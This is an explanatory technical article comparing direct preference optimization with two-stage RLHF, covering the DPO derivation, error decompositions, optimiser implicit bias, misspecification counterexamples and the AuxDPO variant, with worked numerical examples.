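# Equivalent optima and different trained models: what theory, experiment and practice show about preference optimization

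## From a population optimum to a trained model

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training that adjusts the model using many comparisons, in which people, or sometimes other models, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a scoring model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate scoring model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same mathematical problem as RLHF and showed that, under certain assumptions, both methods have the same best possible model.

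Training produces the model that the optimiser has reached on the collected data when the run stops. This is rarely the best possible model, so two methods can share an optimum and still produce different models. How much the models differ depends on several gaps that learning theory treats separately.

### Three models and the gaps between them

A training method has an objective, the quantity it is designed to minimise. This is usually the average of a loss, which is a penalty for a poor output on one example. The population optimum is the model that minimises the objective over the full distribution from which the data are drawn. The empirical optimum minimises the same objective on the finite dataset. The trained model is the model a particular optimiser has produced when it stops, and it may be neither optimum.

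There is a complication about what counts as a candidate. A network of a given design can express only some functions, its model class, so the best model within the class may be worse than the best function overall. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, put all of this into one sum. Write R for the expected loss over the full distribution, and let B be the best function of any kind, C the best model in the class, N the empirical optimum and T the trained model. Then, on average over random draws of the dataset,

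R(T) − R(B) = [R(C) − R(B)] + [R(N) − R(C)] + [R(T) − R(N)].

The left side is the excess error. The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from limiting the model class and does not shrink with more data. The second is the estimation error, which comes from working from a sample. It shrinks as the dataset grows and tends to rise when the class gets larger, because a flexible class can fit accidents of the sample. The last bracket is the optimisation error, which comes from stopping short of the empirical optimum.

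Stopping before the exact minimum of the empirical objective is often sensible and doesn't necessarily make the model worse, because that objective is only an estimate of the population objective. Bottou and Bousquet compared four gradient-based optimisers for problems where data are plentiful and computing time is the limit. The stochastic ones, which update on one example at a time, were the worst at finding an exact minimum but performed best on new data, because they processed more examples in the time available.

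The sum relies on Bottou and Bousquet's assumption, made "for simplicity", that each of the optima exists and is unique. Large neural networks often have far more parameters than the data can determine, and then many different models reach the same minimum training loss. The "empirical optimum" is then a set of models. An optimiser can minimise the training loss exactly and still reach a model that does better or worse on new data than another in the set. So in addition to the three errors, we have to consider which minimiser training reaches. An optimiser's tendency to reach one particular solution among many that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

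### Same optimum, different precision

Two methods with the same population optimum can give different results on finite data because of estimation error alone. Suppose we estimate the centre of a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ from n measurements. The sample mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, while the sample median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, both would give the same centre with unlimited data.

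With n measurements, the variance of the mean is σ²/n, and the variance of the median is about 1.57σ²/n when n is reasonably large. For σ = 1 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.100 for the mean and 0.125 for the median, and the median would need about 157 measurements to be as precise as the mean is with 100. The model class contains the right answer and both minimisations are exact, so the whole difference comes from how each objective uses a limited sample.

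The median can be more accurate than the mean when some measurements are faulty. If 2% of them come from an instrument with the same centre but ten times the standard deviation, the mean's variance rises to 2.98σ²/n, while the median's rises only to about 1.63σ²/n. The ranking reverses even though both methods still have the same population optimum.

The two objectives share a population optimum because the distribution is symmetric. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has a long right tail and a median of about 0.69, so the two objectives have different population optima. Collecting more data measures that difference more precisely but does not remove it. An equivalence that relies on an assumption about the data can fail when the assumption is false, which matters for DPO because its derivation needs an assumption about human preferences.

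### Same loss, different solution

A single data point can leave a choice among many minimisers. For example, a linear model with weights w1 and w2 should output 5 for the input (1, 2). Its squared error is zero whenever w1 + 2·w2 = 5, so the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit exactly.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For this problem the gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) can only move along the ray through (1, 2). Gradient descent stops where that ray meets the line of solutions, at (1, 2). (The solution equals the input only by coincidence, because 1² + 2² = 5.) The same argument works in general. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that if gradient descent converges to a minimum on an underdetermined linear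 problem of this kind, it reaches the one closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance, whatever the step size.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Both weights here start at zero and need to increase, so they stay equal. Setting w1 = w2 in the equation gives (5/3, 5/3). The step size has to shrink during training, because with a constant step of 1 the weights would alternate between (1, 1) and (2, 2) forever. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that for one linear equation, sign descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. They study it as a simplified stand-in for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. AdamW, a variant of Adam, is the usual choice for training language models.

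Both solutions have zero loss, but they are different models. Each outputs 10 for the input (2, 4), while for the input (1, 0) gradient descent's solution outputs 1 and sign descent's outputs about 1.67. Nothing in the training data favours either answer.

The split arises because the two rules measure the length of a step differently. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) describes both as versions of steepest descent, with gradient descent measuring a step by its Euclidean length and sign descent by the largest change in any one coordinate. Gunasekar and colleagues show that an optimiser does not always find the solution that is smallest by its own measure. For steepest descent under other measures of length, the end point can depend on the step size, and in one of their examples even infinitesimally small steps do not lead to the smallest solution.

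The solution in this problem also depends on the starting point and on which inputs the data cover, and the same is true in preference training. If gradient descent begins at (1, 0) instead of zero, it ends at (1.8, 1.6), and preference training always begins from a model that already has a great deal in its weights. Repeating the same example doesn't change the line of solutions. If the distribution produces only inputs proportional to (1, 2), the population objective has the same line of minimisers, so even unlimited data don't single out one solution. Adding one example with an input in a different direction would leave only one.

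### What preference training adds

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x). The model therefore defines a distribution over responses to each prompt, which is called a policy. The policy class is the set of policies that the model's parameters can express. Training starts from a fixed reference policy and discourages the model from moving far from it. The reference policy is normally a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses.

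The data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. To get from such pairs to an objective, one needs a theory of how people choose, and both RLHF and DPO normally use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r and that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is the logistic function of the difference,

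P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%. The probability of choosing the higher-reward response is about 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and about 95% when they differ by 3. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them.

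Two-stage RLHF begins by fitting an explicit reward model, a separate network that gives a whole response one score. It chooses the network's parameters so that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices that the annotators made. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce responses with high scores. Chasing the score alone would be risky, since the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. The second stage therefore maximises a KL-regularised objective:

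expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence. Suppose there are two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Raising the probability of the better response to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.4 and the divergence by about 0.37. This change raises the objective if β = 0.5 but lowers it if β = 2.

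DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its logistic loss depends on the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The loss falls as this ratio for the preferred response increases relative to the ratio for the dispreferred response.

The two methods also differ in where their responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses sampled from the policy as it changes. DPO in its original form is offline. In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but the second stage is online: the current policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them, with no new human judgements. This pairing of methods with response sources is a convention, and developers can run DPO online too, as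 Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of these methods. An ordinary comparison of RLHF with DPO therefore changes at least two things, the presence of a separate reward model and the source of the responses, and a difference in results doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

All the gaps from the general theory reappear here, and in RLHF they arise twice. The reward model has a limited class, a finite dataset and an optimiser that stops after finitely many steps. The policy stage has its own versions of these limits and also inherits the reward model's mistakes. In DPO the gaps arise only once, because the policy class also serves as the reward model class. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Bottou and Bousquet's error decomposition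 to DPO. Its upper bound on the excess loss has a term for finite data and one for imperfect optimisation, and it splits the approximation error into two parts. One part comes from a network that is too small, and a larger network removes it. The other arises when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it remains however large the network becomes.

The bound concerns how well the policy predicts preferences between pairs of responses. Wills and colleagues state explicitly that this does not guarantee better generated text. The bound also applies equally to every minimiser of the empirical loss, so it cannot be used to predict which one training will reach.

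These distinctions help explain two claims that seem to conflict. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly optimising the same objective as existing RLHF methods. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, because the DPO loss can have minimisers that RLHF would never select. The 2023 result from Rafailov and colleagues is a theorem about optima that relies on assumptions about the policy class and how people choose. The model a developer trains can differ from the optimum because of the limits of the policy class, the finite dataset, where the optimiser stops and which minimiser it selects. Which of these differences does a proof of equal optima rule out?

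## Proof: what the derivation of DPO establishes

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation shows that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy given unlimited data, an unrestricted policy class and exact minimisation. The derivation takes only a few lines of algebra, but each line depends on a condition that real training may not meet. Some of these conditions are necessary for the two methods to agree, while others only affect whether the policy they agree on is the right one.

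### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose we know the reward r(x, y) of every response y to a prompt x, and write ρ for the reference policy. An unrestricted policy can have a separate distribution for each prompt, so we can solve the problem one prompt at a time. For a policy π, the KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. Since r equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), we can combine the two sums:

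J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their total, which is called the partition function. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, q).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, only at π = q, so the objective has its single maximum there. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β makes this reweighting stronger. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula, which is older than language models, to models of human choice in which a person maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default.

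As an example, take three possible responses A, B and C, with β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.693 (ln 2) | 1.386 (ln 4) |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Optimal probability | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
| Implicit reward | −0.642 | 0.051 | 0.744 |

The third row adds up to Z = 1.9, and dividing by 1.9 gives the optimal probabilities. The objective at this optimum is ln 1.9, or 0.642. The reference policy scores 0.485. A policy that always produces C has the highest expected reward, but its divergence is so large that it scores −0.223.

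### From the policy back to the reward

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum because reinforcement learning needs only a sample of responses.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by using the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

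r(x, y) = β log[q(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. The second is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β log[q(y1|x) / ρ(y1|x)] − β log[q(y2|x) / ρ(y2|x)].

The last row of the table confirms this for the example. Each implicit reward is 0.642 below the true reward, because log Z = 0.642, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. With either set of rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 2/3 that people prefer B to A, 2/3 that they prefer C to B, and 4/5 that they prefer C to A.

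The final step is to replace the unknown q with the policy that we are training, and to look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Let y_w be the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one, and let σ be the logistic function. The DPO loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss is the same logistic loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues also extend DPO to rankings of several responses, where the partition function cancels in the same way.

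To see why the loss has its minimum at q, suppose that annotators compare A and B many times and choose B in a fraction p = 2/3 of cases. Let m be the implicit reward of B minus that of A. The average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

where the second term comes from the comparisons that A wins. The derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the minimum is where σ(m) = 2/3, which means m = ln 2. The loss there is 0.637. Doubling m to ln 4 raises the loss to 0.685, because the larger margin makes A's wins look very improbable. These minority choices are what stops the margin from growing without limit.

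The correct margins determine the ratios between the probabilities. In the example, the probabilities of A, B and C must be in the ratio 1 to 1.2 to 1.6. They must also add up to 1, so the only possible policy is (0.263, 0.316, 0.421).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios excludes no pattern of preference that an explicit reward model could represent, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Exactly one member of each such family is the implicit reward of some policy. For instance, the rewards (0, 0.693, 1.386) and (5, 5.693, 6.386) belong to one family, whose implicit reward is (−0.642, 0.051, 0.744). Training an explicit reward model can produce any member of the family unless its developers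 fix the reward of one response. In DPO, the implicit reward is the only possible member because probabilities must add up to 1.

Rewards in the same family can still differ in how easy they are to train with. Rafailov and colleagues note that subtracting β log Z from the reward does not change the optimum of the reinforcement learning stage. Without the subtraction, however, the gradient estimates can be very noisy and the training unstable.

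### What each step needs

The table below lists the conditions of the derivation, the steps that use them and the consequences when they fail.

| Condition | Step that uses it | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | Turning reward differences into choice probabilities | Both methods fit the wrong curve, and the policy they share is not the best one |
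| The policy class is unrestricted | Solving for the best policy in closed form | The two methods can have different optima |
| The reference policy gives every response some probability, and β is above zero | Writing the reward as a log-ratio | A response that the reference policy never produces stays at zero, whatever its reward |
| Comparisons link all the responses | Going from reward differences to a single policy | Many policies have the same minimum loss |
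| Data are unlimited | Treating the frequencies of choices as true probabilities | Both methods take on the same sampling error |
| Minimisation is exact | Treating the trained model as the optimum | Each method can stop at a different distance from its optimum |

With unrestricted classes, DPO and standard RLHF reach the same policy even if the Bradley-Terry model does not describe people's choices correctly. Zeng and colleagues derive the model by assuming that a person perceives the reward of each response with some random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the standard Gumbel, the choice probabilities are logistic. If the errors are normally distributed, the curve has a slightly different shape. Both methods would still fit a logistic curve to the same choices and reach the same policy, but it would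 not be the best policy for the rewards that people actually have. DPO would differ from a version of RLHF whose reward model used the correct curve.

The derivation assumes an unrestricted policy class, but a weaker condition is enough. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, RLHF and DPO both achieve the maximum of the KL-regularised objective if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains q. This is because the best of all policies is also the best in any smaller set that includes it. When the policy class leaves q out, the closed form no longer describes the policy that RLHF finds, and the two methods can produce different policies even with unlimited data.

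The example shows why coverage matters. If annotators compare only A and B, minimizing the loss fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.2 but leaves the probability of C open. The policies (0.409, 0.491, 0.1) and (0.045, 0.055, 0.9) have the same loss, though the first produces C 10% of the time and the second 90%. RLHF has a similar problem, because the comparisons don't constrain the reward of C. In both cases, the probability of C depends on how a neural network extrapolates from the responses in its training data, and the proof gives no reason to expect a reward network and a policy network to extrapolate in the same way.

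Annotators don't have to compare every pair directly. If they compare A with B and B with C, the two margins add up to the margin between A and C. The pairs also don't have to come from the reference policy. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the class is unrestricted, each margin has its own correct value, so showing one pair more often gives it more weight in the average loss but does not move the minimum.

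Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling responses from the reference policy, which in principle can cover every response that policy can produce. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses. This brings the reference policy closer to the model that produced the data, but any dataset of practical size contains only a tiny part of what a language model might write.

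Exact minimisation evidently failed in one experiment in the original DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method achieved for a given divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved more reward at every level of divergence than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO used the true reward directly. A perfect optimiser with access to the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO, so the PPO runs must not have reached the best available policies.

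### Agreement on a finite dataset

A finite dataset does not by itself make the two methods differ. Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times and choose B six times, then compare B with C ten times and choose C seven times. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward ln(6/4) ≈ 0.405 higher than A's, and C a reward ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 higher than B's.

For RLHF, the closed form multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 1.5 and 3.5, which after rescaling gives the policy (0.303, 0.273, 0.424). DPO reaches its minimum loss when the implicit rewards have the same two differences, which gives the same policy. The true optimum is (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). Both methods give B too little probability by the same amount because they rely on the same twenty choices.

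In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result that also covers restricted classes. They begin by asking what the second stage of RLHF could add, since a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons and sampling responses from the policy cannot create any.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy. The objective has an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, and β is 1. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Each policy defines a reward function, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to a response. The theorem requires exact optimisation and a reward class consisting of exactly these functions for the policies in the policy class. Under these conditions, fitting a policy directly to the comparisons gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then running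 reinforcement learning.

Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly minimise the same logistic loss over the same set of functions. If the minimiser is unique, both fits find the same function, so the fitted reward is the logarithm of the directly fitted policy. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to exp(r). Exponentiating the fitted reward undoes the logarithm and returns the directly fitted policy. That policy belongs to the policy class, so the reinforcement learning stage can reach it.

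The second theorem puts the reference policy back and concerns DPO itself. Matching classes are no longer enough, because the reward model chooses among functions of the form log π, while DPO chooses among functions of the form log π − log ρ, and in a restricted class these can be different sets. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a realizability condition, which requires the policy class to contain both the policy that minimises the DPO loss over all policies and the one that does so when the reference terms are removed from the loss.

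For the twenty choices above, the policy that minimises the loss without the reference terms is (0.167, 0.25, 0.583). Multiplying it by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the DPO policy, (0.303, 0.273, 0.424). The closed form for RLHF does the same multiplication, because the fitted reward is the logarithm of the first policy. A policy class that contains both policies satisfies the condition. If the class contains only the DPO policy, a reward model from the matching class might be unable to represent the reward that leads to that policy.

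Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. Swamy and colleagues assume a unique minimiser for simplicity and note that the argument otherwise applies to sets. If there is more than one minimiser, the theorems show that the two methods share the same set of optima, but not which optimum each training run reaches. If every annotator makes the same choice about a pair, the best margin is infinite and there may be no finite optimum to compare.

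The requirement of matching classes is also hard to meet. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which outputs a probability for each token, with one that outputs a single score. According to Swamy and colleagues, the two networks then share most of their design. But this does not guarantee that they can express the same set of reward functions. The networks sometimes also differ greatly in size. Shi and colleagues point to a 2022 system by Ouyang and colleagues with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. Swamy and colleagues do not take their theorems to predict that the methods will perform equally well, and their experiments investigate why two-stage training often does better.

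### Does the equivalence depend on a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation implicitly assumes the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response more probability than the dispreferred one. They say this assumption can fail when the reference policy is poor.

Their argument uses the log-margin of a policy, which is log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). It is positive when the preferred response is the more probable one. From the closed form,

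optimal log-margin = reference log-margin + (reward difference)/β.

If the reference policy disfavours the preferred response strongly enough, the optimal log-margin is negative. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the reference log-margin exceeds −(reward difference)/β for every pair in the data. They say the two methods otherwise optimise "fundamentally different objectives".

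The formula is correct, but the derivation of DPO does not require the optimal log-margin to be positive. The Bradley-Terry model defines preferences in terms of rewards. To match it, the optimal policy has to increase the reference policy's log-margin by the right amount, whatever that margin is.

An example with only two possible responses shows where the proof goes wrong. Suppose β = 1, the reward difference is 1 and the reference log-margin is −2. The reference policy then produces the preferred response 11.9% of the time. The optimal RLHF policy has a log-margin of −2 + 1 = −1, so it produces that response 26.9% of the time, but annotators choose it in 73.1% of comparisons.

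Yang and colleagues argue that the RLHF policy does not minimise the DPO loss, but their calculation includes only the comparisons in which the annotator chose the response with the higher reward. They shift some probability from the lower-reward response to the higher-reward one. If this raises the log-margin from −1 to 0, the loss in their calculation falls from 0.313 to 0.127. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, annotators choose the lower-reward response in the remaining 26.9% of comparisons, and the shift increases the loss on those. Shi and colleagues, for example, write the DPO loss for unlimited data with both outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The RLHF policy minimises that loss, and the same shift raises it from 0.582 to 0.665.

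Another sign that the proof cannot be right is that this calculation never uses the condition on the reference policy. The loss on the majority choices falls whenever the margin grows, whether the reference log-margin is −2, 0 or 5. If the argument were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF have different optima for every reference policy, including those for which they are equivalent according to the other half of the theorem. There, Yang and colleagues argue that the RLHF policy minimises the DPO loss because it reproduces the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This is true only when the loss includes both outcomes, so the two halves of the proof rely on different losses.

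Restoring the reversed labels removes the "only if" part of the theorem. With unlimited data and an unrestricted class, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum for any reference policy that gives both responses some probability. Elsewhere in their appendix, Yang and colleagues write DPO's optimal log-margin as the reference log-margin plus the reward difference divided by β, the same as their formula for RLHF. A real dataset may contain only one label for each pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But this happens whether the reference policy is good or bad, and it also affects the reward model in RLHF.

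Yang and colleagues are right that the shared optimum can be a policy nobody wants, which matters in practice. In the example, DPO training starts with a loss of 0.693 and can lower it to 0.582 at best. At that point the model still writes the dispreferred response 73.1% of the time, though someone watching only the loss would think training had succeeded.

They also warn that DPO can become trapped in this region because its gradient weakens as the log-margin rises towards zero. But when the loss includes both outcomes, the average gradient in the example reaches zero at a log-margin of −1, where the loss is at its minimum. Perfect optimisation of DPO or RLHF would also stop there. A smaller β raises the optimal log-margin in the same way for both methods. At β = 0.5 the optimum is 0, and below that β the preferred response becomes the more probable one.

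As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization, which adds a term to the RLHF objective that encourages a positive log-margin. The corresponding loss requires an extra margin for each pair, which is larger for pairs that have low probability under the reference policy. In the example, an extra margin of more than 1 would make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one at the optimum. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and report a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals do not overlap, but the gap between them is small.

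This is some evidence that constrained preference optimization is useful, but it doesn't bear on whether DPO and standard RLHF are equivalent. The new objective has a different optimum from both. It addresses a weakness they share, which is that a strong KL penalty preserves the reference policy's mistakes.

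## Counterexamples with unlimited data: restricted models and inconsistent preferences

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy class contains the best policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A model is misspecified when no member of the model class matches the process that produced the data. Examples with only three possible responses show that, under misspecification, the optima of DPO and RLHF can be far apart and DPO's optimum can be worse than the policy training started from.

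### DPO as a weighted projection

Every policy in a restricted class has an implicit reward, and together these rewards form a set that is much smaller than the set of all reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO with unlimited data chooses the reward in this set that minimises

Σ n(i, j) × KL(p(i, j), p′(i, j)),

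where the sum runs over pairs of responses. Here n(i, j) is the number of times annotators compare responses i and j, p(i, j) is the probability that they prefer i, and p′(i, j) is the probability that the candidate reward predicts. The divergence is between two distributions with two outcomes each. This formula takes one step to derive, because the average logistic loss on a pair equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the annotators. Gopalan and colleagues describe the result as a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express.

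If the set contains the true reward, all the divergences can be zero at once and the weights n(i, j) make no difference. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs annotators compare most often. How often a pair appears usually depends on how someone collected the data rather than on how good the responses are.

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3. No value of θ makes responses 1 and 2 both more likely relative to response 3, because any change in θ that multiplies one response's probability relative to response 3 by some factor divides the other's by the same factor.

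With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a shared constant. Matching the true reward difference between responses 1 and 3 requires θ = 1, while the difference between 2 and 3 requires θ = −2 and the difference between 1 and 2 requires θ = −0.5. The table shows what DPO learns from different mixtures of comparisons, alongside the policy in the class that maximises the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

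| | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
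| DPO, almost all comparisons between 2 and 3 | −2 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85. DPO has still minimised its loss, because annotators prefer response 1 to response 3 in 73% of comparisons, and the trained policy's implicit reward predicts exactly that rate. The policy ranks the other two pairs in the wrong order, but this adds little to the loss because those pairs are rarely compared.

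The imbalance doesn't have to be extreme. If the remaining comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs, θ becomes positive once about 65% of comparisons are between 1 and 3. Gopalan and colleagues state their result for large β, where the implicit rewards are approximately linear in the parameters. In this class the differences between implicit rewards are exactly linear in θ, so the failure occurs for every β, with θ = 1/β.

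Poor coverage cannot explain the failure. The reference policy gives every response the same probability, and annotators compare every pair.

RLHF finds the best policy in the class if its reward model has learned the true rewards. An unrestricted reward model learns them from any of these mixtures, because unlimited data include plenty of comparisons even for a rare pair. The second stage then cannot lower expected reward, because it can always keep the reference policy, which has zero divergence. Any other policy that scores at least as well on the KL-regularised objective must have enough extra expected reward to offset its divergence penalty.

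### A repair: AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues designed a variant called AuxDPO, which relies on the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy in a restricted class. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and small changes in θ move probability between responses 1 and 2 while leaving response 3 almost unchanged. The best θ is then approximately (r1 − r2)/(2β), which stays the same if the rewards of responses 1 and 2 increase by the same amount.

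The true reward (1, 2, 0) is the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The policy class can express the first vector as an implicit reward, and the second does not affect the best θ. DPO goes wrong because it uses the policy alone to fit both.

AuxDPO adds an offset to the implicit reward of each response and trains the offsets together with the policy. It allows only offsets that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged, which in the example means equal offsets for responses 1 and 2. The sum of implicit reward and offset can now match all three pairs exactly, so the result is θ = −0.5/β regardless of how often each pair is compared.

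Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF policy when β is large. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 at β = 10, where the exact optimum is about −0.053. At β = 1 it gives −0.5, which is in the right direction but only halfway to the optimum near −1. Ordinary DPO with equally frequent pairs does almost as well at β = 1.

For language models, AuxDPO trains two offsets for every preference pair and uses a penalty to keep them within the permitted set. Because a large model has far more trainable parameters than there are offsets, usually only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and these would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation for large models therefore enforces the constraint loosely, one batch at a time, and prevents the offsets from shrinking to zero, but the theorem does not cover this version.

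Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers, and RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with good and bad responses. In all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, AuxDPO improved the ranking of right over wrong responses more than DPO did. They also had Llama-3.1-8B write answers to MMLU-Pro questions. It scored 25.4% before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

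These are large gains, but the experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF policy. The gains could also come from the separate offset for each response absorbing mislabelled pairs. However, Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This restricts the policy class more severely, so the result fits the misspecification explanation.

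### When the reward model is restricted too

Gopalan and colleagues assume in their comparison that RLHF has access to the true reward. In practice, RLHF's reward model also comes from a limited class, and Shi and colleagues analyse each combination of restrictions on the reward model and the policy. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score every policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

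| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Policy class does not contain it | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can be better, and they are equal if both classes express the same rewards |

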